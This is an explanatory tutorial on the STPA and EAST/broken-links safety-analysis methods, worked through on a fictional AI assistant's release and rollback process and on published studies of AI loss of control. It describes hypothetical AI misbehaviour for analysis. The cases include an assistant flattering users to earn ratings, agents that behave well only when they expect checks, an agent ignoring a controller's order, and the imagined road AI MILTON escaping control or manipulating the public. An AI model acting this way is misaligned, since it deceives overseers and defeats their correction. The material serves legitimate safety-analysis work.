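A safety constraint is a limit on the system's behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft in flight. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce such constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. STPA therefore doesn't produce a probability, and a company that wants to know whether something will happen to one user in a thousand or one in a million needs other evidence.

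A hierarchical control structure is a diagram of who or what directs each process, through which actions and with what feedback. Control here means any way of keeping behaviour within safe limits, such as a law, a maintenance schedule, an interlock or an insurance policy. According to Leveson's chapter in the primer, the most effective control is to make it in people's own interest to behave safely.

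A process model is a human or machine controller's representation of the state of the process it directs. A thermostat's process model is little more than a temperature reading, while a pilot's is much richer, and psychologists would call it a mental model. Feedback keeps the process model up to date, and accidents can happen when the model no longer matches the actual state of the process.

Leveson and Thomas give an example from the University of Graz, where the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking even though they were the same as those in the real aircraft. A real aircraft tips forward slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement. The pilots didn't feel the stop, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but the best solution was to add the missing movement to the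 software.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The first step in STPA is to say what the analysis is meant to prevent. The release example has one loss and one hazard, and the analyst numbers them so that later results can refer back to them:

- **L1:** harm to a user.
- **H1:** the assistant, in public use, endorses users' dangerous beliefs or plans [L1].

A real company would list more of both. However, Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, because a longer list is hard to review and makes omissions harder to notice.

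The analyst then turns the hazard round to get a constraint, and adds a second constraint in case the first one fails:

- **C1:** the assistant, in public use, must not endorse users' dangerous beliefs or plans [H1].
- **C2:** if it does, the company must detect this and limit the harm [H1].

Neither constraint mentions a solution. "Install a filter for medical topics" would be premature, because the team might then overlook something better.

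### Step 2: the control structure

Analysts usually draw the control structure with the highest authority at the top, control actions as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | What it directs | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The release manager and both teams | Goals, deadlines, budgets | Progress reports, overall ratings |
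| Release manager | The version in public use | Approve release; roll back | Test results; ratings, complaints and length of conversations |
| Training team | The candidate version | Set training signals | Users' ratings, weaknesses found in tests, reasons for a rollback |

The controlled process at the bottom is the assistant in conversation with its users. The evaluation team is missing from the first column because it gives the release manager information but cannot order or block a release, so in control terms it acts as a sensor. Users aren't controllers either, although a complaint may make the company act. Leveson and Thomas compare this to a pilot who declares an emergency. Air traffic control has to respond, but the pilot has no authority over it.

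To check the feedback, the analyst takes each controller's responsibilities and asks what the controller would have to know to carry them out:

| Release manager's responsibility | What the manager must know | Feedback that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a candidate that endorses dangerous plans out of public use [C1] | Whether the candidate endorses them | None, because the agreed tests cover only factual accuracy and forbidden topics |
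| Withdraw a version that turns out to endorse them [C2] | What the current version says to users who have such plans | Ratings, and complaints from users who blame the assistant |

The release manager has the authority to prevent the hazard but lacks the information needed to do so. The broken-nodes analysis found a related gap by starting from the rating log. Here the analyst started from a person's job and found this gap before considering any particular mistake.

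### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, doesn't give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action fits at least one of them, though an analyst can still miss some actions.

The fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time. Both decisions in the release example qualify, because an approval stays in force until somebody withdraws it, and a rollback lasts until somebody restores the newer version. The right-hand column lists the requirement derived from each unsafe action. Every row traces to hazard H1 and, through it, to loss L1.

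| | Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Not given | The manager does not approve a corrected candidate while the version in use endorses dangerous plans | The manager must approve a corrected candidate when the version in use endorses dangerous plans |
| A2 | Given | The manager approves a candidate that endorses dangerous plans | The manager must not approve such a candidate |
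| A3 | Mistimed | The manager approves a candidate before anyone has tested its replies to dangerous plans | The manager must not approve a candidate before these tests |
| A4 | Stopped too soon | The manager halts the release of a corrected version while some users still have the one that endorses dangerous plans | The manager must continue until every user has the corrected version |
| A5 | Applied too long | The manager leaves an approval in force after a change to the assistant's instructions has led it to endorse dangerous plans | The manager must withdraw approval when such a change has this effect |
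| B1 | Not given | The manager does not roll back when the version in use endorses dangerous plans and the previous one did not | The manager must roll back in this situation |
| B2 | Given | The manager rolls back to a version that endorses dangerous plans more often than the current one | The manager must not restore such a version |
| B3 | Mistimed | The manager rolls back more than X hours after the version in use starts to endorse dangerous plans | The manager must roll back within X hours |
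| B4 | Stopped too soon | The manager ends the rollback before the training team has corrected the newer version | The manager must keep the rollback in force until then |
| B5 | Applied too long | The manager keeps an old version that endorses some dangerous plans after a corrected one is ready | The manager must end the rollback when a corrected version is ready |

(A1 to A5 concern "approve release", and B1 to B5 "roll back". The company has to choose X, and Leveson and Thomas leave such numbers open in their own examples.)

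Refusing a release or rolling one back can expose users to the hazard, as A1 and B2 show, even though people tend to think of either as the cautious choice. A company that simply makes releases harder to approve may therefore also delay a correction.

Each entry has five parts. In A2, these are the controller (the manager), the type (given), the action (approval), the context (the candidate endorses dangerous plans) and the link to a hazard. The context describes the real situation, which may differ from what the manager believes.

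Some rows overlap. If the analyst treated an approval as a single command, the fourth type would not apply and A5 would disappear, but the same danger would still appear in B1, where the manager fails to roll back. The company's ability to roll back is not a reason to delete A2, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the rollback might come too late.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a correct action could fail to take effect. For an unsafe action, the analyst works backwards through four possible causes. The controller may have broken down, it may follow a bad rule for choosing actions (its control algorithm), it may have received a harmful instruction from another controller, or its process model may be wrong.

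**Scenario 1: the manager approves a candidate that endorses dangerous plans (A2).** Training on thumbs-up ratings has made the candidate agreeable, and it passes all the agreed tests. The release manager approves it because the manager's written rule is to approve any candidate that passes.

Nothing has failed here, but the manager wrongly believes the candidate is safe. No test result contradicts this belief because no test includes a user with a risky plan. The manager's rule is also flawed because it treats a pass as evidence about things nobody tested. If the rule had required a test for each hazard, the missing test would have blocked the release.

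Leveson and Thomas insist that a scenario also explain why the feedback was missing. Suppose the evaluation team wrote its tests in response to complaints that an earlier version got facts wrong. Nobody was assigned to compare the tests with the list of hazards, and leadership's deadline left no time to do so.

**Scenario 2: the manager does not roll back a version that endorses dangerous plans (B1).** After the release, ratings rise and conversations get longer, and the company records both accurately. The manager correctly infers from them that users like the new version, but also concludes that it is serving them well.

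Aircraft brakes can go wrong in a similar way. In an example by Leveson and Thomas, the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero during anti-skid braking while the aircraft is still moving. The automatic brake controller concludes that the aircraft has stopped, so it does not brake. More accurate sensors would not help in either case, because the controller draws the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement.

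**Scenario 3: the manager orders a rollback, but some users keep the new version.** The company restores the old version on its website, but its phone app keeps using the new one. The manager gets no confirmation and assumes the order has worked. The manager's decision was right, so this scenario does not fit any row in the table of unsafe actions. The 2013 primer counted a fifth case alongside the four types, in which a controller gives an order but nobody carries it out. The 2018 handbook deals with this case in step 4.

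The scenarios lead to more specific requirements than the unsafe control actions do:

| What the scenario revealed | Requirement | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| No test includes a user with a dangerous plan | The evaluation team must test replies to such plans | Scenario 1, A2, H1, L1 |
| The manager's rule accepts a pass on incomplete tests | The manager must not approve a candidate until every hazard has a test | Scenario 1, A2, H1, L1 |
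| Nobody compares the tests with the hazards | The leadership must give someone this job and time to do it | Scenario 1, A2, H1, L1 |
| The manager treats approval by users as evidence of safety | The company must also measure harm in a way that does not depend on users' approval | Scenario 2, B1, H1, L1 |
| The manager cannot see whether a rollback has worked | The manager must receive a report of which version each group of users has | Scenario 3, H1, L1 |

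The trace is useful when somebody wants to drop a requirement. If a new leader asks why the evaluation team spends two days on conversations about medicines, the staff can follow the row back to the loss behind it, which is harm to a user. The trace also shows what to reconsider when the assistant or the list of losses changes.

### Prompts for AI systems

Step 4 depends heavily on the analyst's imagination, and an analyst who has worked on brakes may not know how an AI system can go wrong. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues list ways AI could cause trouble in each part of a control loop. They intend the list as a set of prompts for step 4 and as a common vocabulary for people who worry about losing control of AI.

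In STAMP, control is lost whenever a system breaks a safety constraint. Many writers on AI use "loss of control" for a much more drastic situation, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to get it back. Every such situation is also a loss of control in STAMP's sense, but the reverse is not true. The release in the example could hurt many users while the company remained able to roll it back within minutes.

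In the arrangement that Barrett and colleagues analyse, people are the controller and the AI is inside the process they control. The release example has the same arrangement, so their prompts are easy to try on it:

| Part of the loop | Prompt, in brief | Release example |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | People depend on the AI and are unwilling to restrict it | The new version brings in subscribers, so the leadership resists a rollback |
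| Control algorithm | People relax a safeguard after a quiet period | The company stops testing for dangerous plans after six months without a complaint |
| Process model | The AI has learned a goal close to the intended one, and tests do not separate the two | Staff think that training rewards helpfulness, but it rewards approval |
| Controlled process | The AI follows only the instructions that fit its own priorities | The assistant skips an instruction to suggest seeing a doctor when the user wants encouragement |
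| Sensors | The AI affects the information that people receive about it | Flattering replies earn good ratings |
| Actuators | A correction has effects that nobody foresaw | A new instruction about medicines makes the assistant refuse harmless health questions |
| Delays | A correction takes effect too late | A rollback waits until the manager returns on Monday |

An actuator is whatever carries out a control action. For an AI system, it might be a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model), an added safeguard or an emergency shutdown. People often carry these out, so organisational delays matter as well as technical ones.

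The prompts about process models are the most specific to AI. People may overestimate what a system can do and rely on it for a task that is too hard, or they may underestimate it because it performed below its real ability in tests. They may not notice that it is facing situations unlike those in its training data. The most troubling case is a system that detects when people are testing it and behaves well only then. An evaluation like the one in Scenario 1 could then include the right questions and still mislead the release manager.

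### A demonstration on chat monitoring

Barrett and colleagues tried their prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency. A messaging company gives the agency access to the chats of suspected terrorists, and an AI agent reads them and flags any bombing plans. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat.

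The analysis produced 13 scenarios. In one, suspects switch to new code words. The controllers notice, but threats get through while the update waits for testing and approval. In another, developers trained the agent to value privacy, so it does not flag conversations when a flag would reveal who was speaking. In a third, the agent can predict which conversations the controllers will check and follows its instructions only in those.

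In a fourth scenario, the controllers tell the agent to flag every use of a certain word. The agent finds that this would overwhelm the human reviewers with false alarms, so it ignores the order. When the controllers notice the missing flags, they force the agent to comply, which makes the system more dangerous. An analyst who assumed that obedience is always safe would miss this hazard.

Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many of its prompts fitted the case. This is weak evidence, because they wrote both the prompts and the case, and several scenarios are prompts with the details filled in. Showing that the prompts help would require comparing analysts who use them with analysts who do not. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with others and do not claim that it is the best.

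The choice of losses also affected the result. The agent's respect for privacy appears only as a cause of missed bombs, because the list of losses does not include the privacy of innocent people. If those people had helped write the list, an agent that flagged too much would also have counted as a danger. One row of the detailed results mentions people affected by false alarms, which suggests that the list was too short. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to revise the hazards when this happens.

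Barrett and colleagues set wide limits on their work. They leave out:

- several AI agents working together or colluding;
- systems that improve themselves, or modify their own training or architecture;
- systems with no single controller;
- controllers that are AI systems, or people who use AI to help them control;
- people who deliberately undermine control;
- the layers of management and regulation above the controller, except for their effect on its safety constraints.

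They also focus on systems already in operation, although a few rows of their table concern the decision to deploy. The prompts are therefore more useful for analysing the rollback decision than the training that made the assistant so agreeable. People most fear several of the excluded cases, and a control diagram with one controller and one AI would not help much in analysing them. For example, two agents could each respect their own constraints and still produce a hazard together.

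### When the controller is a learned model

In the release example the assistant is part of the controlled process. An analyst could also treat it as a controller, because its replies influence what users do, but this creates a serious problem in step 4. There the analyst is supposed to ask what the controller believed and what rule it followed, but a learned model has no process model that anyone can look up and no fixed control algorithm.

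In conventional software, as Leveson notes, variables may hold the process model. If an automatic brake doesn't engage, an engineer can find the variable for "the aircraft has landed" and trace why it had the wrong value. A chat assistant has no variable labelled "this user is ill" and no written rule for answering such a user. Training has spread whatever serves these functions across a huge number of internal values, which change with the next version. In Barrett and colleagues' chat-monitoring case, adding a single keyword to the agent's instructions might make the agent less accurate overall, and nobody could predict this from the change.

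Barrett and colleagues point out that people are hard to inspect too, and STPA has always included them. Both a human brain and a large AI model are "grown" networks that outsiders cannot easily read. The comparison is limited because engineers have decades of experience of how pilots and operators get confused, and can interview them afterwards, but have much less experience with learned models. An assistant can also explain its reply, but the company can't easily check that the explanation is true. Barrett and colleagues accept that an AI's speed, and the scale on which it could deceive people, may be quite unlike anything human.

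The objection holds for causes inside the model. An analyst who writes that the assistant "believed the treatment was finished" is guessing, and the usual remedy of correcting the belief at its source may not be available.

The first three steps don't require such guesses, because an unsafe control action describes what the controller does and what the real situation is. Take the action "warn the user", in a conversation about medicines. The four types suggest four kinds of test:

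- the assistant gives no warning when a user plans to stop a medicine they need;
- it warns a user against stopping a medicine that their doctor has told them to stop;
- it warns the user only after several encouraging replies;
- it gives a warning but drops it when the user objects.

The evaluation team can run all four without knowing anything about the model's internals. The last two need conversations with several turns, so a test set of single questions would miss them.

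Tests of this kind can't establish that the assistant will never endorse a dangerous plan, which is what C1 demands. Suppose that it gets through 1,000 independent test conversations without a single bad reply. A standard statistical rule gives an upper limit for the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence:

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 per cent

If a million users described such plans in a year, this would still allow up to 3,000 bad replies. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the assistant doesn't behave differently when tested. The company can therefore bring a learned model closer to meeting C1 but can't verify that it does, so safety depends heavily on C2, which requires detecting bad replies and limiting the harm.

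STPA is still most useful here. An analyst can't inspect the assistant's process model, but can ask the release manager what they believe about the assistant and why. The resulting controls may also work without a full explanation of the model's behaviour. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but can still prevent whole classes of accident by analysing its hazards. Releasing each version to a small group first and keeping a rollback ready would limit the harm from a bad version, whether the cause was the training signal, a strange instruction or something nobody had thought of.

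Analysts also need a way to tell when the analysis is out of date. Leveson observes that most accidents follow a change that undermines an assumption behind the safe design. She proposes that analysts record these assumptions and that the company watch for signs that they no longer hold. In the release example, one assumption might be that the test conversations cover the kinds of plan users describe. Each new model version or group of users is a reason to check that assumption again.

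Feedback that depends on the AI needs particular attention. When security is a concern, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst ask how an adversary could fake, alter or block each piece of feedback. The analyst can also ask how the AI could do the same. An AI can distort feedback without hostile intent. For example, an assistant that flatters its users improves the ratings the company uses to judge it.

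Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, trying to draw one could at least help designers see that they should not build the system. But an analyst can draw an arrow labelled "shut down" whether or not the shutdown would work, so the drawing helps only if somebody has good evidence that what each arrow represents would work.

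### Common errors

Most errors in STPA are visible in the wording, so a reviewer can catch many of them without knowing the system well.

| Draft entry | What is wrong | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: "The rating log fails" | It names a component failure, which is only one possible cause | "The assistant, in public use, endorses users' dangerous beliefs or plans" |
| Hazard: "The assistant behaves unsafely" | It doesn't say what unsafe means | As above |
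| Unsafe action: "The manager approves the release" | It has no context, and approving a release is usually fine | "The manager approves a candidate that endorses dangerous plans" |
| Unsafe action: "The manager approves a release, and a user is harmed" | It gives the result in place of the context | As above |
| Unsafe action: "The manager approves a candidate that they wrongly think is safe" | It describes a belief, which belongs in step 4 | As above |
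| Scenario: "Missing test" | It is a single factor, with no account of how it leads to harm | Scenario 1 |

The most damaging mistake is to write a hazard as a component failure. An analysis that started with "the rating log fails" would miss Scenario 1, in which the log works perfectly. Listing single factors has a similar effect, and Leveson and Thomas warn that it turns STPA back into an FMEA.

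Experienced people make these mistakes too. One of the unsafe control actions in the chat-monitoring demonstration is that the human controller "believes the AI agent is safe" and puts it back into use. This mixes the action with one possible cause, the controller's belief. The controller might also put the agent back because a superior ordered it, or because the agency had no other way to read the chats. It would be better to write that the controller puts the agent back into use while it is still missing bomb threats, and to leave the reasons for step 4.

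An arrow in a control structure means only that a way to send the feedback or command exists or is planned. The feedback may never arrive, and a controller may give an order that nobody follows. A reviewer cannot tell from the wording whether an analyst has assumed that feedback arrives, so for each feedback arrow they should ask who sends the information, what would prompt them to send it, and what the controller will assume if nothing comes. In the release example, the "complaints" arrow depends on users realising that the assistant gave them bad advice. If the manager takes an empty inbox to mean that nobody was hurt, the missing feedback has the same effect as a false report that all is well.

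## Breaking information links with EAST

Analysts use Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) to draw a system as networks of tasks, actors and information. In its broken-links extension, they remove the connections one at a time and ask what risk follows. For example, they might ask what could happen if a complaint never reaches the release manager.

The method depends on a theory of how teams know things. Stanton (2023), in *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)*, treats awareness as a property of the whole system, spread across people and machines. Each has a different part of the information, and the system works well if these parts are compatible and reach whoever needs them. An analyst therefore has to ask not only whether the release manager "was aware" of a danger, but also where the information was and how it should have reached the manager.

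### Drawing the three networks

Each network consists of nodes and the links between them:

| Network | Nodes | What a link means | Example from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Activities | One task follows, accompanies, influences or depends on another | Evaluate the candidate → decide on release |
| Social | People, organisations and machines | One passes information to another | Evaluation team → release manager |
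| Information | Facts that the actors use | One fact bears on another | Users' ratings – length of conversations |

An analyst can start the task network from procedures and project plans, then ask the people who do the work which steps they skip or reorder. The best evidence for the social network is a record of real messages. *Representing distributed cognition in complex systems* (Stanton, 2013) studied a submarine returning to periscope depth, using a transcript that recorded the time, sender, receiver and words of each message. Figures in Stanton (2023) add up to 196 messages among nine actors, who used 29 of the 72 possible links.

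Interviews and documents require fewer resources but reveal less. In *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, Stanton and Harvey interviewed one military expert twice, read official documents, and had the expert comment on their drafts. From this they learned who communicated with whom, but not how often. They accept that such a network can be useful even if it is incomplete, since nobody can know whether it includes every connection.

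*Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* notes that people cannot talk during some tasks, so key presses or other behaviour may be more informative than speech. In the release example, much of the information would travel in files and on dashboards. The analyst might learn from a procedure that the evaluation team sends the manager a test report, but would need observation or an access log to confirm that the manager opens it.

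To build the information network, the analyst lists what the messages contain and what each task requires. The list for the submarine included depth, course and contacts (other vessels the crew had detected). Transcripts and documents supply most of the items, and interviews help find facts that people need but never receive.

EAST used to involve more work than this. Waterson and colleagues list six component methods, including hierarchical task analysis, which divides a job into smaller and smaller steps. In the submarine study, Stanton skipped these intermediate methods and drew the networks directly, and Stanton and Harvey did the same.

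### Combining the networks

The task network has an arrow from evaluation to the release decision, but doesn't show what information is sent or who sends it. To find out, the analyst combines the networks by recording, for each link, what information it should carry, who has that information and who needs it.

In the release example, T2→T3 runs from the evaluation team to the release manager. It should carry the scores for factual accuracy and forbidden topics, and a description of what the tests covered. T4→T1 runs from the users to the training team and should carry ratings and complaints.

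A combined network can also show which facts nobody in the company has. If a user falls ill after following the assistant's advice, the user knows about it, and perhaps a doctor does too, but neither is linked to the training team unless the user complains.

### Measuring the task network

Density is the number of links divided by the number there could be. In a network of five tasks, each could send information to four others:

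Possible directed links = 5 × 4 = 20

Density = 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35

A node's in-degree is the share of the other nodes that send something to it, and its out-degree is the share it sends something to. T1 receives information from T2, T4 and T5, so its in-degree is 3/4.

| Task | In-degree | Out-degree |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Set training signals | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| T2 Evaluate the candidate | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
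| T3 Decide on release | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| T4 Monitor use | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| T5 Roll back | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The average of either column equals the density, 0.35, which is a quick way to check the arithmetic.

Closeness describes how few steps it takes to get from one node to all the others. The analyst divides the number of other nodes by the sum of the shortest distances to them. T4 reaches T1 and T5 in one step, T2 in two and T3 in three, so its closeness is 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57. T5 needs one, two, three and four steps to reach the other nodes, so its closeness is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40.

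A node's betweenness is the share of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through it. The other four tasks form 12 ordered pairs, and the shortest route passes through T1 for six of them, so T1's betweenness is 0.5. No shortest route passes through T5, so its betweenness is zero.

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) calls a node "key" if it scores at least one standard deviation above the network's average. By this rule, T1 is key for in-degree, and T2 and T4 are key for out-degree. Mistakes in three different tasks can feed directly into training, so an analyst who is short of time could reasonably check the links into T1 first.

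But the scores don't measure danger. T5 scores lowest, or ties for lowest, on all four node measures, although rolling back is the quickest way to withdraw a harmful version. The release manager's decision has a low in-degree because it depends on a single source, the evaluation team. That makes it fragile, since nothing else can correct a misleading test report before the release.

The submarine figures have the same limit. The captain sent or received 24 messages and the operations officer 103, but this doesn't make a lost message to the captain less serious. The measures cover who communicates with whom, and sometimes how much, but not what the messages contain or what happens if they are wrong.

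Density also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. If the release example treated monitoring and rollback as one task, it would have four tasks and five links, and its density would rise from 0.35 to 0.42 without any change in the company. Even a real increase in density is ambiguous, because extra links can provide a second source of information or let problems spread by another route. *The application of a system based risk management framework and social network* (2023) concluded from a network analysis that formal regulations and standards would make autonomous shipping more resilient. That is plausible, but adding a regulation to the diagram would create the same link whether or not anyone followed it.

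### Removing the links one at a time

Stanton and Harvey introduced the broken-links approach in 2017 as an alternative to methods that classify human errors. They argue that most, if not all, accidents happen at least partly because information fails to get from one actor or task to another. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, one of their examples, the crew on the bridge did not know whether the bow doors were closed. Rasmussen gives far more weight to years of separate decisions that had reduced the ship's safety, so the missing information is only part of the explanation.

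The procedure has three steps, which the analyst repeats for every link in the task and social networks:

1. Take one link and list the information it should carry.
2. For each item, suppose that it does not arrive, and write down the resulting risk.
3. Propose a way to prevent or reduce the risk.

The analyst doesn't break links in the information network. Stanton and Harvey reason that information doesn't fail by itself, so any failure must come from an actor or a task.

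Stanton and Harvey tried the technique on a Royal Navy exercise in which a Hawk jet simulates a missile skimming the sea towards a frigate. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, so its pilot judges height from the waves. The sea therefore appears in the social network as an actor that sends information but receives none. The navy raised the minimum height after a Hawk struck the sea in 2000, and again when less experienced pilots joined. Stanton and Harvey found 137 risks by breaking 19 social links and 12 task links. They also concluded that flying higher made the pilots safer but gave the frigate's crew less realistic practice against low missiles, which put the crew at greater risk in a real attack.

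The navy could easily have missed that trade-off if it had assessed only the danger to its pilots. However, Stanton and Harvey described the trade-off in their account of the case before they broke any links. The case therefore shows that the technique can represent a risk moving from one group to another, but it is weak evidence that the technique would have discovered such a shift.

Here is the result for two links in the release example:

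| Link | Information lost | Resulting risk | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2→T3 | Scores for factual accuracy | The manager approves a version that confirms a user's false belief about a medicine | Block approval until the manager has the scores |
| T2→T3 | Scores for forbidden topics | The manager approves a version that encourages plans the company has banned | Block approval until the manager has the scores |
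| T2→T3 | What the tests covered | The manager takes a pass as evidence about dangerous plans that nobody tested | List untested hazards at the top of the report |
| T4→T1 | Users' complaints | The team keeps rewarding replies that have already hurt people | Send complaints about harm directly to the team |
| T4→T1 | Users' ratings | The team cannot tell which replies people find useful | Alert the team when ratings stop arriving |

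The missing description of the tests leads to the same false belief as the first STPA scenario. With broken links, the analyst can find this problem with much less work, using only the link and a list of the information it should carry. But this works only if the list includes "what the tests covered". An analyst who copied the headings of the existing test report would have missed it.

If the ratings were lost, the team would know less about what users find useful, but the assistant might become safer, because the ratings were pushing it towards agreeing with everyone. The procedure has no step that would lead an analyst to notice this, because it is based on the assumption that information helps when it arrives.

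### An AI that manages a state's roads

McLean and colleagues applied the broken-links method to MILTON, an imagined artificial general intelligence that runs the roads of one Australian state around 2050. MILTON controls self-driving vehicles, signs and surveillance systems, and a human team monitors it. The system's goals are safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance.

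The research team invented the system and drew its abstraction hierarchy in three online workshops. Six of them then met for two days to draw the networks, using the hierarchy, published research and a STAMP control structure of Australia's existing roads. The task network has five high-level tasks, which contain 37 smaller ones. The social network has 33 actors, and the information network has 41 items of information.

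The analysis found 363 risks, 141 in the task network and 222 in the social network. Many involve ordinary information failures. For example, if crash data doesn't reach vehicle manufacturers, they can't use it to design safer cars. A less obvious group of 73 risks concerns public relations. People who distrust MILTON might demand its removal even if the roads were improving.

Another 21 risks, 11 from tasks and 10 from actors, concern MILTON removing itself from human control. Several follow naturally from missing information: its controllers don't receive its plans, its explanations or a record of its behaviour, so they can't tell whether to intervene. In another, MILTON never receives its objective functions (the formal statement of its goals) and may pursue goals of its own. This risk depends on a further assumption that can't be derived from the network, because an AI without a stated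 goal might also do nothing.

The controllers show that an actor can be important to risk without being central in the network. All five social risks that the article prints as examples of lost control involve information missing from MILTON's messages to its controllers. Yet only three of the 33 actors have a lower in-degree than the controllers, so a reader looking for key nodes would overlook them.

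McLean and colleagues call the effect on learning a core finding, because missing information would prevent MILTON or the road system from improving. They sorted the risks by whether they would hold back MILTON, the road system or both. If these groups don't overlap, they contain 362 of the 363 risks, so knowing that a risk affects learning doesn't help anyone decide which risks to deal with first.

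The analyst McLean broke the links in both networks, and Salmon reviewed the results. King sorted the risks into categories, and McLean reviewed that work. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the other authors then checked the broken-links analysis. Someone reviewing a finished list is more likely to notice a wrong entry than a missing one. If two people had broken the links separately, comparing their lists would have given a better idea of what was missing.

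Nobody outside the research team checked the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues explain that no experts were available because, as far as they knew, nobody was developing such a system. Even without experts on MILTON itself, police officers, traffic controllers and bus companies could have commented on the information they would need from it.

### Where the 546 links came from

McLean and colleagues write that the social network includes only two-way interactions between MILTON and other actors. With 32 other actors, this allows at most:

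32 × 2 = 64 directed links

Density = 64 ÷ (33 × 32) ≈ 0.06

But they report 546 links and a density of 0.51, which they describe as relatively high.

Their measures for individual actors explain most of the discrepancy. If the network contained only MILTON's links, every other actor could send information to just one actor and would have an out-degree of at most 1/32, or about 0.03. The police have 0.81, which means that they send information to 26 actors. MILTON's own out-degree of 0.59 corresponds to 19 actors. Its closeness is 0.71, which is what results if it reaches those 19 in one step and the other 13 in two:

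32 ÷ (19 × 1 + 13 × 2) ≈ 0.71

Two-step routes from MILTON require links between other actors, so the measures must come from a network that includes such links.

The 222 social risks probably come only from MILTON's own links. McLean and colleagues list as a limitation that they left out interactions between other actors, and the number of risks is consistent with this. MILTON sends information to 19 actors and receives it from 12, which makes 31 links with about seven risks each, compared with about nine for each of the 15 links in the task network. Breaking all 546 social links should have produced at least 546 risks, because each link should carry at least one item of information.

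A smaller discrepancy remains. Converted back into whole links, the out-degrees and the in-degrees each add up to 584. Perhaps the researchers revised the network after calculating one set of figures.

The distinction matters because the study identified key actors and risks using different networks. It used the large network to identify personal apps, the police and social media as key actors. It drew the 363 risks from a smaller network with roughly one in eighteen of those links, which excludes, for example, the links between drivers and the government. McLean and colleagues call these risks a subset.

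### Messages that arrive and still do harm

Broken links covers one kind of failure, in which information does not arrive. Even the original Hawk analysis goes beyond this, with an entry for the aircraft's altitude not adequately simulating a missile. The frigate's crew can detect the Hawk, but it is flying too high, so they receive the information and learn the wrong thing from it.

False information was also part of the 2018 collision in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Stanton (2023) recounts that the automation classified her first as an unknown object, then as a car and finally as a bicycle. Its emergency braking had been disabled. A missing-message analysis could include the absent warning to the driver, but it has no obvious way to represent the three wrong classifications.

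People don't reliably ignore bad information from an AI system. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, published by Ohio State News in August 2025, describes a study that linked inaccurate AI output to bad decisions by its users. In an article for AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers warn that bad predictions tend to make experts perform worse. Someone who gets no prediction at least knows they have to work without one.

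Information can also come too late, like the tower's wind data at Warsaw, or there can be too much of it. An analyst can extend the technique by asking about these failures for each link:

| Failure | T2→T3: test results | T4→T1: ratings and complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The manager decides without them | The team trains without them |
| False | The candidate behaves well only during tests | Users praise replies that later hurt them |
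| Late | The results arrive after the approval | Complaints arrive after the next version's training |
| Excessive | Five alarming replies disappear in a 300-page report | A few complaints disappear among a million ratings |

This extension catches the central problem in the release example, where the ratings arrive on time but measure approval instead of safety. It also makes the analysis up to four times as long. Stanton (2023) lists wrong information as a possible future development of EAST, so the extension is not yet a standard part of the broken-links method. Net-HARMS already has a list of risk modes.

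Some of the most worrying possibilities in the MILTON study also involve messages that reach their destination. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might use social media to turn the public against human drivers, or persuade insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. They inferred this from the central position of social media and apps in the network. Breaking links could not have revealed this risk, because such a campaign needs the messages to get through.

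The basic procedure also misses combined failures, because it considers one failure at a time. In the release example, a bad version might go out if the test results never reach the manager, but monitoring could still prompt a rollback. If signs of trouble also fail to reach T5 from T4, the bad version stays in use. Seven links make 21 pairs, which an analyst could work through in a day or two. MILTON's 15 task links make 105 pairs, and its 546 social links make nearly 149,000, so on a large network the analyst would have to choose which combinations to examine.

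### Teams with an AI member

There seems to be no EAST study from 2025 or 2026 of people working with a real AI teammate, though researchers have studied such teams with other methods. Park and Nixon (2025), for example, studied conversations in which people solved problems with an autonomous agent based on GPT-4. They used a program that sorts words into psychological categories and a technique for analysing group communication. These methods suit studies of how an AI teammate changes a conversation, whereas an EAST analyst would ask who had which information, who needed it and whether it reached them.

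Text-based teams would be convenient to study this way because the software can record the sender, time and content of every message, whereas Stanton and Harvey had to reconstruct their network from one expert's account. But even with a complete log, the analyst could not tell whether a person had read the AI's warning or believed it, and would still need to interview the team.

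## Tracing how one risk creates another with Net-HARMS

Broken-links analysis covers only information that does not arrive. Net-HARMS covers more ways for work to go wrong, and analysts use it to trace how a problem in one task affects the next.

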